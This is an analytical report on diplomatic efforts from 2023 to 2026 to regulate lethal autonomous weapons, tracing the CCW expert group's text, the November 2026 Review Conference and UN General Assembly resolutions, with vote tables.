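The two sides disagreed about the value of the final text. The United States called it a "significant accomplishment" and praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement. Brazil complained that the final version, unlike all previous ones, did not require the weapons to be reliable and predictable or their use to be traceable. It also found the prohibitions weaker, in particular because the text no longer recognised a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the absence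 of a requirement that humans authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Ireland regretted that the text had dropped legal reviews for modified systems and any role for ethics. The drafts of May and December 2025 had included a limit to military objectives by nature, but it was removed before the last session began.

The group did agree on how to characterize lethal autonomous weapon systems, after years of failing to do so. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the key paragraph and compares it with earlier drafts. The earlier drafts described "functionally integrated" components, while the final text describes a combination of weapons and components "operating together". The article argues that this could cover a loose network of sensors and software in which the parts that find, check and attack a target change from one attack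 to the next. Unexpected interactions are most likely in such networks, so the broader wording could help anyone who later wanted rules on escalation.

Another phrase, however, narrows the definition by requiring that the system be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This would seem to exclude machines that could only disable other machines, the kind ICRAC had worried about in 2013. But most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill the people in it, so the requirement may exclude few weapons in practice.

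In den Bosch summarised the elements for the preparatory committee under humanitarian law, control and human judgement, risk mitigation, and responsibility. He mentioned no clause on the security concerns (arms racing, escalation, the threshold for war and proliferation). None of the 26 states mentioned one either, though several listed at length what the final text had lost.

That silence is good evidence that neither the elements nor the 2025 drafts contain anything on arms racing or escalation, since a clause on either subject would have been contentious enough to attract comment. It is weaker evidence about proliferation. The risk mitigation measures could repeat the mild 2019 principle on terrorists and proliferation without attracting comment, and India said that the elements "build upon and concretize" the 2019 principles.

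The late cuts probably harmed security more than the lack of a clause on it did. The draft that the ICRC described in August required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These requirements were meant to serve humanitarian law, but they also matter in a crisis. A commander who knows how a machine will behave is less likely to start a clash by accident, and traceability is relevant to the question Greece had asked in 2015 about attacks of unknown origin. The predictability requirement was the closest the drafts came to dealing with escalation, although it would not rule out unexpected interactions between machines.

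### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped to regain in negotiations what they had lost. Brazil, Austria, Norway and the ICRC called the weakened text enough to begin negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

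The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Pakistan said the convention's credibility depended on the decision.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and plainly wanted a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the draft in square brackets, the usual mark of disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and nobody seemed to know what it was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a call for states to "negotiate"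 an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both had been removed.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", in the words Løvold quotes from the decision. This goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. It leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and because the work proceeds by consensus, any party can stop the instrument from becoming a protocol.

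Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The American position is less clear. In September the United States said it would take several years, more sessions and expert subgroups "to develop an instrument", with most of the effort going into how existing humanitarian law applies. In November it was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold blames both governments for weakening the text, but nearly all the specific objections in the account are Russian.

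Ziegler also quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, as welcoming "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Løvold thought states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to look outside the CCW.

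## Why did the General Assembly take up the question, and did the scope widen there?

Governments that wanted rules on autonomous weapons turned to the UN General Assembly in 2023, two years after they failed to get a negotiating mandate in the CCW. Large majorities have backed a resolution there every year since. By 2024 the Assembly's text covered all four security concerns, which the 2019 guiding principles had not. But the concerns appear in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons. In the operative paragraphs, it asked for reports and discussions and left the main work to the CCW in Geneva.

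### What the Assembly offered

The Assembly has 193 members, while the CCW has 128 parties. States outside the CCW can attend the GGE, but they have no say in what the parties decide. Egypt, for example, is not a party, but it has a vote in the Assembly and voted for the first resolution in the First Committee on 1 November 2023. It told the committee that humans must remain responsible for any use of lethal force, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports. The Assembly is also easier to attend, because every state has a mission in New York but some have none in Geneva, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

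The Assembly also decides by vote. Its resolutions do not bind states, but a majority can push a treaty forward even if a few states object. In 2013, after three governments blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it.

The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, so a delegation could hardly argue there that arms racing belonged in another forum. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that earlier talks had overlooked proliferation, the risk of an arms race, the lower threshold for conflict, ethics and human rights law, and that the Assembly could give these issues more attention.

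Austria led the sponsors, and its reasons were broader. Alexander Kmentt, the head of disarmament at the Austrian Foreign Ministry, told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that he wanted the issue "much higher on the political agenda". He hoped to build momentum in the Assembly while the GGE moved on to negotiating a binding treaty. He seems to have wanted the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the Geneva talks.

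Other governments worried that a second forum would compete with the GGE. India opposed parallel rules, Russia opposed leaving the CCW, and in a 2025 statement the United States called the GGE "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". The sponsors tried to reassure them in the 2024 resolution, which required any talks in New York to be "in full complementarity with" the GGE's mandate.

There is little sign that the General Assembly's work in New York weakened the GGE talks in Geneva. In 2025, Bruun and colleagues instead found that governments were holding back in other forums because they were waiting to see what the GGE would produce.

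### The votes of 2023, 2024 and 2025

The first resolution built on a joint statement on autonomous weapons that seventy states had delivered to the First Committee in 2022. The tallies below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the Assembly | Abstaining in the Assembly | What it ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
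| 79/62 (December 2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Ukraine and five eastern NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania); also China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | No new meeting; "further exchanges" encouraged |

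Russia and Belarus voted no each time. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025. Ukraine and five NATO members on the alliance's eastern edge abstained in 2024, perhaps because they were reluctant to support limits on weapons they might need. Of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

The sponsors still had to bargain, even though the General Assembly decides by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few highly militarised states had demanded changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States strongly opposed ordering treaty negotiations that year, and the resolution did not order them. The sponsors had the votes to pass a stronger text, but they had reason to compromise because a treaty without the main military powers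 would achieve less.

Opponents could also ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs. In 2024 the Assembly voted separately on ten preambular and nine operative paragraphs and kept them all, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Under the CCW's consensus practice, one state that held out could have removed any of them.

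### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the 2025 one. Israel went from abstaining to voting no. Bruun and colleagues suggest several likely causes for these changes, including the change of US administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording.

The change of administration is probably the most important reason the United States opposed the 2025 text after supporting the 2024 one. The 2025 text was less demanding. It set up no new consultations, and it referred to the Secretary-General's calls to "commence" treaty negotiations, where the 2024 text used "urgently conclude". The United States also voted against other disarmament texts that autumn, and was the only country to oppose the committee's resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals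 contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). This looks more like a general change in how it voted than a new view of autonomous weapons.

The names in the table for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and Bruun and colleagues give the same ones. The UN library's catalogue entry for the General Assembly resolution, however, lists Russia and China as additional sponsors, which is almost certainly a clerical error. Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, and the entry's note cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, although the vote took place at the 52nd. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 20 states that had joined Austria as sponsors when it submitted the draft in October and 30 by the committee vote, with neither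 Russia nor China among them.

### How the paragraph on security changed

Each resolution has a preambular paragraph on security, and a comparison shows how far the sponsors widened it.

| | 2023 | 2024, and the draft of October 2025 | Adopted in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapons may harm | Global security, and regional and international stability | The same | "International peace and security" |
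| Arms racing | Included | Included | Included |
| Lower threshold for war | Included | Included | Included |
| Escalation | Not named | Included, with "miscalculations" | The same |
| Proliferation | Included, naming non-state actors | Adds "unauthorized recipients" | The same |
| Other harms | None | Worsening "existing conflicts" and humanitarian crises | Worsening "conflicts" and humanitarian crises |

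The largest change came in 2024, when the sponsors added escalation and miscalculation to the text, and 166 states voted for it. In 2013, no government had warned that machines could escalate a crisis.

The 2025 change was smaller. The UN General Assembly draft of 14 October still referred to "global security and regional and international stability", which the sponsors replaced with "international peace and security" before the committee vote on 6 November. Neither text records who asked for the change. The sponsors also removed international criminal law from the list of laws that apply to the weapons, so they may have been making concessions on several points. A simpler explanation is that they wanted consistent wording, since "international peace and security" is the UN Charter's phrase and already appeared in the draft's first operative paragraph.

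The revision may have lost some meaning, because "stability" in arms control often refers to whether rivals have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and that incentive can grow while peace holds. But the paragraph still names escalation and miscalculation, so any loss is slight. The sponsors also removed "existing" before "conflicts", so the wording can cover wars that have not yet begun.

### What the Assembly asked states to do about it

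The operative part of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names none of the four concerns. In paragraph 1, states call for an approach that includes "security perspectives", but commit themselves only to encouraging further exchanges. In paragraph 2, they place the issue "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW, nearly the same phrase that steered the Geneva talks towards humanitarian questions in 2013. In paragraph 3, they ask the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In paragraph 4, the last, they put the subject on the next year's agenda.

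The separate votes show which parts governments disliked. At the request of the United States, Iran and Russia, the Assembly voted on eleven paragraphs one by one. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives these results in the full Assembly:

| Paragraph | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race, escalation and proliferation (preamble) | 149 | 0 | 8 |
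| The Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations (preamble) | 140 | 3 | 14 |
| A comprehensive approach, including security (operative 1) | 147 | 0 | 10 |
| Completing the CCW's elements, with a view to negotiations (operative 3) | 138 | 5 | 14 |

Even the six states that voted against the whole resolution did not vote against its paragraph on security. More states objected to the paragraph that returned the work to the CCW, very likely because it mentioned future negotiations. The vote on the security paragraph is better evidence than silence in Geneva that governments did not oppose discussing security. It does not show how much they cared about the subject, because voting for a preambular paragraph commits a government to very little.

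### The Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations

The first resolution led to a report by Secretary-General António Guterres in the summer of 2024. Seventy-three states contributed views, some of them jointly, and the Red Cross and civil society groups sent another 33 submissions. The Assembly had invited governments to discuss more than humanitarian law by asking for humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. Klare found that many contributors were frustrated with the GGE's slow progress and thought it had neglected the ethics of letting machines kill. The states that replied were a minority of the UN's members, and probably those most interested in the subject.

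The consultations ordered in 2024 took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, and 96 states attended. They were the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the UN had mandated at its New York headquarters. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross opened the meeting by calling for a binding treaty, and the GGE's chair briefed delegates on the Geneva talks. Experts then spoke on legal, humanitarian, security, technical and ethical questions, and states discussed each briefing with them. China, Pakistan and the United States took part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

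Bruun and colleagues report that many states particularly welcomed the chance to discuss human rights outside armed conflict, for example when police use the weapons, and security, including proliferation to armed groups. The human rights discussion clearly widened the scope, because the CCW does not cover policing. Security had its own expert briefing, as it did in Geneva in 2015 and 2016, but the delegates had no mandate to turn the discussion into rules. Most still preferred the CCW for the time being and saw New York as a complement to it.

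Kmentt had regretted that the Assembly authorised only two days of talks. Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet in New York again and to aim for treaty negotiations in 2026, but the 2025 resolution called for neither.

### Stability and escalation in the talks on military AI

Since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI as a separate subject. It includes software that helps commanders choose targets or analyse intelligence, even when a human fires the weapon. Like an autonomous weapon, such software can speed up a crisis by leaving people less time to think.

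The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, governments issued a non-binding *Blueprint for Action* that listed arms racing, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. An expert commission set up by the first summit published its recommendations in September 2025. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026.

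The same two countries took the issue to the Assembly in 2024. Their resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. Thirty-one states replied, fewer than half the number that contributed to the earlier report. Contributors warned of shorter decision times, miscalculation and unintended escalation, and many thought these dangers were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated UN process and confidence-building measures between neighbouring states.

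In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed the resolution. Poland and Türkiye sponsored it but abstained the same day on a separate resolution on autonomous weapons. Neither resolution restricted any weapon, and only the one on autonomous weapons mentioned negotiations. Some governments may have found it easier to talk about security where no treaty was expected.

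The Assembly was firmer about nuclear weapons. In another resolution that day, it demanded that humans keep control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) reproduces the demand as the first operative paragraph. This was the most direct response to the risk of escalation in any of these texts, and it had the least support. Governments were more willing to agree that machines might escalate a conflict than to accept a demand about their own nuclear forces. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

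### The vote of autumn 2026

The First Committee backed a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026, with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023, so support has been high from the start but has not grown. Support for the resolution is much wider than support for a treaty, which the campaign put at 98 states in November 2026.

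Those 98 would be a majority of the Assembly's members, but some of them prefer to negotiate in the CCW. Bruun and colleagues had expected the appeal of other forums to depend on what the GGE achieved by the end of 2026. In November the CCW's parties agreed to keep working until 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This gives cautious governments a reason to wait before turning to the Assembly.
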